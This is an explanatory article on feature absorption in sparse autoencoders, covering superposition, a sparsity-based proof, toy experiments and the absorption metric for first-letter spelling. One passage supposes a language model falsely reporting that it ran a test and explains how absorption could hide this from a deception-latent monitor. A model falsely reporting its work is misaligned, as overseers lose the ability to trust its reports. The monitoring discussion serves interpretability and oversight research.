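# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders: what the metric measures and whether it tracks real hierarchy

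## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the spelling task

Sparse autoencoders are networks that interpretability researchers use to split a language model's internal activity into units with one meaning each. Feature absorption is a fault in which the unit for a general concept stays silent on some inputs that contain the concept, because the unit for a more specific concept contributes what the general unit would have. In the standard example, which comes from spelling, an autoencoder has one unit that fires on words beginning with S and another that fires on the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but only the second does. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the effect and built the first metric for it.

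### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer reads this vector through a linear map and adds its output back to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, which *Gears Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* describes as a vector space shared by all layers. The vector's value at one token and one layer is an activation.

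Most work in this area assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the assumption as a weighted sum. If concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and have directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$, then the activation is

$$a = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

Projecting the activation onto $w_1$ measures how strongly concept 1 is present. The projection equals $x_1$ when the directions have unit length and are at right angles to each other.

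A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but language models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that they do this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, of which a high-dimensional space holds exponentially many. Because these directions overlap slightly, the concepts interfere with one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so if two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, reading along the first direction returns $1 + \cos 72° \approx 1.31$ instead of 1. An error of that size is tolerable as long as the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

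Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn this arrangement on their own. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 90% sparsity it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. It is unclear, they add, how much of this carries over to real networks, but superposition would explain why single neurons in real networks rarely mean one thing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If concepts are overlapping directions, the neuron is the wrong unit to study, and we need a method that finds the directions.

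### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on recorded activations of the first. Bricken and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to language models at about the same time. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

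Here $a$ is the activation, $z$ a longer vector that should be mostly zeros, and $\hat{a}$ the reconstruction of $a$. Each entry of $z$ is one latent, with its own row in $W_{enc}$ (the encoder direction) and its own column in $W_{dec}$ (the decoder direction). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with the latent's row and adds a bias. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, so the latent fires only when the result is positive. The decoder multiplies each latent's column by the latent's value and sums the results. A latent's two directions don't have to match, so it can fire on one pattern and add a somewhat different one to the reconstruction, which matters a great deal for absorption.

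Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. It pushes most latents to zero on any given input. The decoder columns have a fixed length, since otherwise training could cut the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening its column to match. Neither term measures meaning, but researchers hope that a description of the activation in few active parts will also be readable to people.

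A newer design, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ latents with the largest values on each input. Another, the JumpReLU autoencoder, sets each latent's output to zero below a learned threshold for that latent, and its loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their total strength.

Early papers used "feature" both for a concept in the model and for a unit of the autoencoder. Absorption is hard to describe without separate terms for the two. Chanin and colleagues use "feature" for a concept that the model represents, whether or not any autoencoder finds it, and "latent" for one hidden unit of one autoencoder. Whether a latent matches a feature is an empirical question.

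An autoencoder's width is its number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and widths of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 are common in work on absorption. Researchers choose the width, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser autoencoder. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give 20 to 200 as the usual L0 range and cite earlier work that found the most interpretable latents there.

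One can then grade a latent as a classifier. Precision is the share of the inputs it fires on that contain the concept. Recall is the share of the inputs containing the concept that it fires on. If a test set has 1,000 tokens beginning with S, and a latent fires on 800 tokens, 760 of which begin with S, its precision is 95% and its recall is 76%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.84.

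Absorption lowers a latent's recall, which is harder to see than its precision. People usually name a latent by reading the text on which it fires most strongly, and those examples can all fit the name even when the latent misses a quarter of the cases. Chanin and colleagues evaluated the "first letter" latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Latents in the sparser autoencoders tended to have high precision but low recall, and the reverse was true in the denser ones.

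### Nested features, splitting and absorption

In this literature, two features form a hierarchy when the presence of one, the child, implies the presence of the other, the parent. For example, "short" implies "starts with S". Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of "pig", which implies "mammal", and "red", which implies "colour". Both features can be present, or neither, or the parent alone, but never the child alone. Hierarchy is therefore stricter than correlation. Umbrellas and rain often occur together, but neither implies the other. The definition does not restrict the angle between the two features' directions, so a parent and its child can be at right angles.

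A faithful autoencoder would fire both the parent and child latents on "short". Under absorption, according to Karvonen and colleagues, it instead learns one latent for the child and another for the parent except where the child is present. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active latent than for two. The "starts with S" latent might then fire on 95% of the tokens it should and miss an arbitrary 5%.

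Feature splitting resembles absorption but is usually harmless. One general latent in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues, who first described splitting, found a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in their 512-latent autoencoder. The next size up, with 4,096 latents, had three. One responded mainly to letters within base64, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

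Chanin and colleagues found a simpler case among the first letters. One Gemma Scope autoencoder has no single latent for "starts with L" but has one for lower-case "l" and one for upper-case "L". Each follows a rule that one can state, and together they cover the general concept, so anyone who wants it can use both. Absorption divides the concept less evenly, because the general latent survives and still appears to mean "starts with L" but does not activate on "lions" and "laser". The first-letter information for those words is in latents that a reader would label "lions" and "laser" without thinking of spelling.

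Feature splitting can be harmless without being informative, though. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed set of 1,000 latents achieved a lower combined loss than the best set of two. The training objective alone can therefore cause splitting, so a tidy family of narrow latents is weak evidence that the model itself represents those distinctions.

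### Probes and ablation

Showing that a latent failed to fire where it should have requires separate evidence that the feature was present, which a linear probe can provide. Researchers collect activations from tokens with known labels, such as whether the token begins with S, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation. The fitted weights form a vector, the probe direction, which is used as a proxy for the feature's true direction. If the probe correctly classifies "short" as an S-word but the "starts with S" latent does not fire on the same activation, the information was available and the latent failed to detect it.

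The substitution can mislead whether the probe succeeds or fails. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random weights, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property. A failed probe does not prove that the property is absent either. When two sparse features share a single dimension with opposite signs, a ReLU can recover both almost fully, but no linear readout explains more than half of the variance of either.

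A $k$-sparse probe tests how well only $k$ of the autoencoder's latents predict the label. Chanin and colleagues first fit a probe on all latents with an L1 penalty, which drives most weights to zero. They keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights and fit an ordinary probe on those. With $k = 1$, this selects the autoencoder's best single latent for the concept. Raising $k$ reveals splitting. For the letter L in the autoencoder just described, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, because the second latent added the other letter case, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. For N, which had not split, F1 stayed flat as $k$ increased. Chanin and colleagues count an F1 gain of more than 0.03 as a split, a rule that *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses.

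Ablation tests cause and effect, which neither kind of probe does. The experimenter runs the model with the autoencoder inserted at some layer, sets a single latent to zero, lets the later layers compute as usual, and records how much some measure of the output changes, such as the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong ones. A large drop means that the model's answer depended on that latent. Since an autoencoder never reconstructs its input perfectly, Chanin and colleagues add the reconstruction error back in, so that the whole effect comes from zeroing the latent.

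### Why first letters

All of these tools need a concept with reliable labels. Earlier demonstrations of autoencoders mostly used toy models, or concepts whose membership was too unclear to compute recall. Anyone can label every token in the vocabulary by its first letter, mechanically and without borderline cases. The 26 letters also provide 26 parents, each with many possible children, because every word implies its first letter.

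The model must also be able to identify a token's first letter, which isn't guaranteed because it receives tokens as whole units rather than as letters. Chanin and colleagues test this with a prompt made of examples. A line such as `tartan has the first letter: T` is followed by one for "mirth" and then by `dog has the first letter:`, which the model should complete with D. They take the activation at the token "dog", before the model has answered, and apply both the probe and the autoencoder to it. Gemma-2-2B, the small open model in their main experiments, identifies first letters well for tokens of any length, but its accuracy at spelling out whole words falls as the words get longer. Because the model outputs the letter, one can also ablate a latent by setting it to zero at "dog" and check whether D becomes less likely.

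*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still uses the same task, with up to ten examples in the prompt, and adds a version for families of concepts.

In the online discussion of *A is for Absorption*, a reader reasonably asked whether spelling is typical of other tasks. The reply was that absorption should appear wherever a common feature accompanies rarer ones, for example "noun" with "dogs" and "cats", though this prediction would need to be tested experimentally. Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the paper, added that the finding concerns how autoencoders obscure the model's workings, not how the model itself works.

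That kind of measurement error matters most to someone who wants to use a latent as an alarm. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent that fires on deceptive statements and another that fires on false reports of having run a test (an invented case, but of the same form as "short"). If the second absorbs the first, the deception latent doesn't fire when the model falsely reports having run a test, yet every example on which it does fire still looks like deception. The activation still contains the information and the autoencoder reconstructs it, but someone monitoring only the deception latent would miss these false reports.

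One could also watch the specific latent, if one knew which it was. A list of labelled tokens reveals the gaps for first letters, but there is no comparable list for deception. If there were, it would probably be better to train a probe on it, since linear probes beat the best latent of every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested on first letters. An autoencoder is attractive as a detector mainly where labels are missing, but without labels nobody can measure its recall.

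## How a sparsity penalty causes absorption between nested features

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty on "short", and it does not have to harm the reconstruction. Every "short" begins with S, so the "short" latent never adds the direction for "starts with S" by mistake. Chanin and colleagues prove that this arrangement lowers the training loss in a simple case and reproduce it in small autoencoders trained on artificial data.

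### The proof

In a simple case, a parent feature and a child feature have directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are orthogonal unit vectors. Each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and the child never occurs without the parent. An input therefore contains both features with probability $p_{11}$, only the parent with probability $p_{10}$, or neither with probability $p_{00}$. The autoencoder has one latent for each feature and no bias terms.

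Chanin and colleagues then consider a family of weights that depends on a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent's encoder and decoder both match its feature. Absorption is complete at $\delta = 1$, where the parent latent's encoder subtracts the child direction as strongly as it adds the parent direction, and the child latent's decoder adds both directions.

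When only the parent is present, the activation is $f_1$. The parent latent then has the value 1 and the child latent the value 0, so the decoder returns $f_1$. When both are present, the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. The child latent has the value 1, and the parent latent has the value

$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta.$$

The decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

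The parent latent supplies $\delta$ less of the parent's direction, and the child latent supplies $\delta$ more. When neither feature is present, both latents are off and the output is zero. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, so the first term of the loss is the same for the whole family.

The sparsity term is not. An input with the parent alone costs 1, and an input with both features costs $(1-\delta) + 1 = 2 - \delta$. The average cost is

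$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

which falls by $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Suppose that the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, as in the toy experiments below. Then $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, and the cost falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

Because the reconstruction error is zero throughout the family, this saving reduces the total loss. Full absorption therefore has the lowest loss in the family for any positive $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ while keeping it positive only makes that advantage smaller.

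The proof compares only weights within one family, so it does not show that sparsity causes absorption in general. Weights outside the family might have a lower loss, and the proof does not show that gradient descent from a random start would reach the family. Chanin and colleagues therefore state their conclusion on the condition that the weights take this form. The proof also assumes that the parent and child directions are orthogonal. If they overlapped by an amount $c$, the child latent would fire at strength $c$ on inputs that contain only the parent, and without a bias to cancel this, the reconstruction would be wrong even at $\delta = 0$.

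### Decoder columns of unit length

In this family, the child latent's decoder column has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, but training usually holds every column at length 1, so the proof overstates how much absorption reduces the sparsity penalty.

The correction is easy, although it is not in the paper. Divide the child latent's decoder column by $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and multiply its encoder row by the same factor. The output stays the same, but on an input with both features the two latents now fire at

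$$(z_1, z_2) = \left(1-\delta,\ \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right).$$

Their sum falls continuously from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, because the second value always rises more slowly than the first drops. With the same frequencies as before, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to about 0.27 instead of 0.25. So the proof's conclusion still holds, but about 40% of the original reduction came from the longer column.

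We can also test the corrected pair on an input with both features by solving for $\delta$ from the first latent's value and checking it against the second's.

### Toy experiments

For their main experiment, Chanin and colleagues built activations from four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature occurs in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million of these activations, using an L1 coefficient of 0.00003.

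When the four features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one in its own latent, in both encoder and decoder. The experimenters then let the second feature occur only together with the first. Its overall frequency stayed at 5%, so a change in frequency can't explain the result. The latent for the first feature kept its correct decoder direction but stopped firing when the second feature was present, and the latent for the second feature now wrote both features' directions. This is the $\delta = 1$ member of the family. The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated features as cleanly as before.

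Absorption occurred in this experiment even though the saving of about 0.03, multiplied by the L1 coefficient, reduced the penalty by only roughly one millionth. The feature directions did not overlap, so absorption doesn't require superposition. The nested pair also showed absorption in a further run with ten features in nine dimensions, where each direction overlapped slightly with the others.

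#### Varying strengths and partial absorption

Features in a language model presumably vary in strength across contexts. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary around 1, the parent latent no longer switched off completely, which they call partial absorption. On an input with both features at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 and the child latent at 1.27.

The first value implies $\delta = 0.78$, and the formula for the second gives $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$, which matches the observed value. The same $\delta$ fits the other samples. If the parent has strength $m$, the parent latent should fire at $m - 0.78$, or at zero if that is negative.

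| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Parent latent, observed | Parent latent, predicted | Child latent, observed | Child latent, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 | 1.27 |

When the parent feature's strength varies, full absorption causes reconstruction error. A fully absorbing child latent always adds the parent's direction at strength 1, so on an input where the parent has strength 0.9, the output overshoots by 0.1. The parent latent can't correct this, because a ReLU latent can add its direction but never subtract it. If the child latent adds only 0.78 of the parent's direction, it usually falls a little short, and the parent latent can fire weakly to supply the rest.

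Partial absorption makes the parent latent's behaviour harder to interpret. In this toy model, the latent fires on the pair only when the parent feature is stronger than 0.78, so the same combination of concepts can activate it in one sentence but not in another. A metric that counts only silent latents would record absorption in the last row of the table but miss it in the first two, although $\delta$ is the same in all three.

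#### Autoencoders without an L1 penalty

The proof relies on a penalty for total strength, where every small increase in $\delta$ reduces the penalty slightly. TopK autoencoders have no such penalty, so the argument may not apply to them. Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs so that $k$ of them are active per input on average. They used twelve features at right angles to each other. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs and the child in 60% of those, while the other ten features each occurred independently in 15% of inputs. With $k = 2$, the absorption pattern was again very clear.

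A likely reason is that the feature frequencies add up to $0.40 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$ features in an average input, slightly more than the two latents that the autoencoder may use. If the child latent absorbs the parent, the pair needs 0.40 active latents per input instead of 0.64, and the total drops to 1.90, which is within the limit. Absorption therefore improves reconstruction here, whereas under an L1 penalty it reduces the penalty.

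Absorption develops differently, though, when the constraint is on the number of active latents, because a parent latent that fires at 0.22 counts as much as one that fires at 1. Partial absorption doesn't reduce the number of active latents until the parent latent becomes weak enough to drop out of the selection. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact threshold for a penalty of this kind, but for a different event, the collapse of several children into one shared parent direction.

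#### Tied weights

Every member of the family with $\delta > 0$ needs an encoder that differs from its decoder. The parent latent has encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1$, and the child latent has encoder direction $f_2$ and decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. A tied autoencoder cannot implement any of these because each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. If a tied child latent's decoder direction included some of the parent's direction, its encoder direction would too, and the latent would tend to fire on inputs that contain only the parent.

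In the four-feature toy model, tying the weights removed absorption, and the autoencoder recovered the true features. It also recovered them with ten features in nine dimensions, but the reconstruction error no longer reached zero. This would be expected, since an encoder that can differ from the decoder can subtract the interference between overlapping directions. The toy model with orthogonal features has no interference, so it doesn't show this drawback of tying.

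### When the child sometimes occurs alone

Features in real data may not be strictly nested. Chanin and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the child occur without the parent 5% of the time, again fixing all strengths at 1. On inputs with both features, the parent latent fired at 0.67 and the child latent at 1.05. The parent value gives $\delta = 0.33$, and the child value matches $\sqrt{1+0.33^2} \approx 1.05$. Absorption was weaker than in the nested case but still present, so detecting it does not show that the features form a strict hierarchy.

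The published proof leaves this case out. The following extension is not in the paper. It uses the original family, without the correction for column length, and adds a probability $p_{01}$ that the child occurs alone. On such an input the activation is $f_2$. The parent latent is off, the child latent fires at 1, and the decoder returns $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The output contains an unwanted $\delta f_1$, so the squared error is $\delta^2$. Collecting the terms of the average loss that depend on $\delta$ gives

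$$p_{01}\,\delta^2 - \lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta.$$

The first term is the cost of adding the parent where it is absent, and the second is the saving where it is present. The minimum is at

$$\delta^* = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\,p_{01}},$$

or at 1 if this exceeds 1. As $p_{01}$ goes to zero, the fraction grows without limit and the best $\delta$ becomes 1, which is the result of the original proof. With $\lambda = 0.02$, full absorption would require at least 100 joint occurrences for every time the child appears alone.

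The ratio $p_{11}/p_{01}$ is the odds that the parent is present when the child is. In the 95% case the odds are 19 to 1. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, tested a much looser pair, in which the second feature occurred in 20% of inputs that had the first and in 10% of those that did not. The odds there are only 2 to 3. With an L1 coefficient of 0.001, the formula gives $\delta^* \approx 0.0003$, and an autoencoder with two latents did recover both features. (With one latent it mixed them, a separate fault that they call feature hedging.)

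Because the formula omits bias terms, it predicts a little absorption even between independent features, since a common parent will often be present alongside an unrelated child. If the decoder has a trainable bias, the same calculation subtracts the parent's overall probability from its probability given the child (and rescales the difference by a factor close to 1 when the child is rare). For independent features the difference is zero, which agrees with the first toy experiment. Absorption therefore depends on how much more common the parent is when the child is present than it is overall.

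The loss depends on how often the two features occur together, how often the child occurs without the parent, and how heavy the penalty is, but not on what the features mean. "Short" implies "starts with S" by definition, while umbrellas go with rain only by habit. But if umbrellas appeared in a training corpus only in rainy scenes, the loss would treat the two pairs identically, and the rain latent could fail to fire on umbrellas. Conversely, a pig is always a mammal, but a language model might not represent "mammal" when it processes a recipe for pork. For the autoencoder, the child then occurs without its parent, which weakens the incentive to absorb. How often features in real models form such pairs is an empirical question.

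The formula predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. In two toy runs with the 95% pair, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 turned partial absorption into full absorption. The parent latent's value on joint inputs fell from 0.61 to 0, so $\delta$ rose from about 0.39 to 1. The formula also predicts an increase, but only from 0.05 to 0.19, and both values are too low by a factor of five or more.

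The published values show one simplification in the family. The child latent fired at 1.05 when the child occurred with the parent, but at 0.95 when the child occurred alone. The lower value is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, the strength that minimises the error when the only available direction is slightly wrong. An encoder that also responds somewhat to the parent can make this adjustment, but the family doesn't include one. For a fully absorbing latent, the adjustment halves the error on inputs where the child occurs alone, from 1 to 0.5. It makes little difference at small $\delta$, so it can't account for the whole discrepancy.

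If both features have strength $m$ instead of 1, the error grows with $m^2$ and the saving only with $m$, so the best $\delta$ is smaller by a factor of $m$. Nobody knows the strengths of the true features in a language model, where each feature also has many partners instead of one. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the usual synthetic experiments as too small and unrealistic to be meaningful for comparing autoencoder designs, a criticism that also applies to Chanin's earlier toy models. Its replacement has 16,384 features with built-in hierarchies and correlations. Because the small models vary nesting and hold the rest fixed, they are still good evidence that nesting is sufficient for absorption, but they are poor evidence for how much absorption to expect in Gemma.

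### Beyond one family of weights

Two theoretical papers derive absorption without assuming the $\delta$ family. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) do so in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using the reconstruction error alone, with no L1 term. Their example is a "dog" latent that should respond to four breeds. They prove that if an encoder can produce this pattern, then for at least one breed, an encoder can also produce the pattern in which that breed has its own latent and the "dog" latent responds only to the other three. They link such patterns to partial minima, where training can get stuck because changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement.

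Tang and colleagues' explanation is weaker than the one based on sparsity. It identifies points where training might stop but not why training would move toward them, and the same theorem about partial minima covers latents that combine unrelated concepts. Their approximate loss also keeps only inputs with a single active feature. It therefore leaves out inputs where the nested features occur together, which is where absorption lowers the sparsity penalty in Chanin and colleagues' account.

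*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives conditions that any solution under an L1 penalty must meet if no small change can improve it. They hold whatever encoder produced the solution, provided that the decoder columns have length 1. One condition applies to any pair of latents, A and B. If B's values are shifted by subtracting their average, then rescaled so that the lowest possible value is −1, the negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of values B takes on inputs where A is off.

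Suppose A is a "dog" latent, B is a "labrador" latent, and both fire whenever they should. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is also off, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two latents have the same direction and are effectively one latent. A faithful nested pair therefore can't be part of an optimal solution, at any angle between its directions. With absorption, the "dog" latent fires only on dogs that are not labradors, so the two never fire together and the conflict disappears. Dorrell describes absorption as ordinary feature splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

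The partially absorbed pair from the experiment with varying strengths also passes this test. Its parent latent is sometimes off while the child latent is on, as in the last row of the table above, and that is enough to widen the range.

Dorrell defines hierarchy only by when each feature is active, so his result, like the simpler algebra, doesn't depend on what the features mean. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so they rule out the nested pair but don't determine whether training will replace it with absorption or a clean split. They also apply to an idealised problem, and an ordinary encoder may not be able to reach its optimum.

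The prediction holds for at least one trained autoencoder. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and found no pair that violated the condition on text like its training data. He did find violations when he ran the autoencoder on French and German Wikipedia or on code, and these tended to be nested pairs. For example, a latent for French loan words, which rarely fires on English text, fired so widely in French that it was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The absence of nested latents is therefore specific to the autoencoder's training data, as one would expect if the objective had removed them. The test covers only latents, so it doesn't show how many of the language model's own features were nested in the first place.

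## The original metric, built on probes and ablation

In a toy model, the experimenter can see directly when the parent latent fails to fire. For a language model, Chanin and colleagues use a probe to show that the parent feature is present, and ablation to show that another latent has the effect the parent latent would normally have. They motivate this design with an example involving a single word.

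### The word "short"

The case comes from a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. Chanin and colleagues ran the autoencoder on a prompt containing "snake", "soggy", "steam", "short", "soccer" and "sax". Latent 6510 fired on every word except "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it as an S-word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "SHORT", fired there instead.

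The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words. With decoder columns of length 1, a latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by this cosine. For example, if latent 6510 fires at 10, it contributes 5.2, and if latent 1085 fires at 50, it contributes 6.0. Latent 1085 therefore adds about as much "starts with S" on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words.

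To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues needed a score for how strongly it favours the right letter. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The score is the logit of the correct letter $y$ minus the average logit of the other 25 letters:

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

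The size of a latent's ablation effect is how far $m$ falls when the experimenter sets that latent to zero. On "short", latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, and all other latents had effects well below 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 6 makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong letter.

This doesn't show that the "starts with S" component causes the effect. Latent 1085 presumably also carries the identity and meaning of the word, and later layers might recognise "short" and recall its spelling from that. Chanin and colleagues therefore removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation. Latent 1085 no longer had a significant effect, so the small component along the probe direction was responsible for the model's answer. This is about as clean as evidence for absorption gets in a real model, but it covers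 one word in one autoencoder.

### From one word to a rate

The metric applies most of this examination to every letter. The steps are as follows:

1. Train a probe for the letter on activations from 80% of the tokens, and use the remaining 20% for everything that follows.
2. Find the main latents. Start with the best single latent according to a $k$-sparse probe, and keep adding the next one as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
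3. Collect the tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter but on which all of the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, pick 200 at random.
4. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on each of these tokens.
5. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe direction, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
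6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of the probe's true positives, which are the tokens that start with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly.

In short,

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{true positives of the probe}}.$$

Searching for several main latents keeps ordinary feature splitting out of the count. In the autoencoder with separate latents for "l" and "L", a metric that accepted only the lower-case latent would count every capitalised L-word as a miss. The method for finding the best single latent matters little, since Chanin and colleagues got nearly identical results when they instead picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe.

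Ablating latents one at a time is slow because the later layers have to run again for each latent. An autoencoder with an L0 of 59 needs around 59 runs per token, since zeroing an inactive latent changes nothing. The metric therefore uses integrated gradients, which estimates all the effects together. This method computes the slope of $m$ with respect to each latent's activation at several points between zero and the actual value, averages the slopes, and multiplies the average by the activation. The estimate would be exact if $m$ were linear in the latents, but it can be wrong where latents interact.

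The metric omits one step from the "short" case, which was to remove the probe direction from the selected latent and ablate it again. A latent with a small component along the probe direction can therefore pass even if its effect on the answer comes from something else, such as the identity of the word, so each token in the count is weaker evidence of absorption than "short" was.

### The thresholds

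Chanin and colleagues chose the three thresholds by looking at examples. They describe each as roughly the middle of a range that gives similar results.

| Threshold | Value | Range that should work as well | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in F1 from another main latent | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Recognises ordinary splitting |
| Cosine with the probe direction | 0.025 | Above 0, below 0.05 | Avoids ablating latents that are plainly unrelated |
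| Lead over the next-largest ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 | Ensures that one latent has a strong and dominant effect |

The F1 threshold is the easiest to justify. Genuine splits in their data raise F1 by 0.05 to 0.1 and other additions raise it by less than 0.01, so a threshold between those ranges separates the two.

A different problem arises when no latent represents a letter well. The $k$-sparse probe still returns its best candidate, which may fire on only a few of the letter's tokens. Latents for individual words would then be counted as absorbing latents, although there was no working parent latent for them to absorb. The original procedure sets no minimum F1 for a main latent. *Tree SAE* otherwise keeps the same first-letter setup, but accepts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

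The cosine threshold of 0.025 excludes very little on its own. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, well above it. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of about 0.021, and roughly one random direction in nine would pass. (This calculation is not in the paper, and real latents are not random directions.) Latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12, almost six standard deviations from zero, which chance would hardly ever produce. But a latent at 0.03 could have passed by chance, and the evidence that it absorbs the feature would then have to come entirely from the ablation.

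The lead of 1.0 is stricter, corresponding to a factor of about 2.7 in the odds of the right letter against a typical wrong one. Chanin and colleagues consider any dominant effect above about 0.5 quite strong, but they wanted only the most obvious cases, in which one latent alone carries the parent's direction. "Short" would pass at any value in the range.

They don't report absorption rates across these ranges, so the claim that the exact values hardly matter rests mostly on their judgement. They did test one other choice, the formula for $m$. Subtracting the average of the wrong letters' logits can hide a shift toward one wrong letter. If an ablation raises a single wrong logit by 5, the average of 25 rises by only 0.2. Subtracting the highest wrong logit instead would reflect the change. On layers 0 to 3 of Gemma-2-2B, the two formulas gave curves of nearly the same shape, with slightly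 lower rates when using the average.

### A worked example

Suppose a letter has 1,000 tokens in the test set (all numbers here are invented). The best single latent has an F1 of 0.70. Adding a second raises F1 to 0.76, a gain of 0.06, so the second latent joins the main latents. A third raises F1 only to 0.765, so the search stops with two.

| Tokens | Count |
|---|---|
| Start with the letter | 1,000 |
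| Of these, the probe is correct | 950 |
| Of these, at least one main latent fires | 650 |
| Of the 950, both main latents are silent | 300 |
| Random sample for ablation | 200 |
| In the sample, one latent passes both tests | 60 |

Scaling the sample to all 300 misses gives an estimated $300 \times 60/200 = 90$ absorbed tokens. The absorption rate is $90/950$, or about 9.5%.

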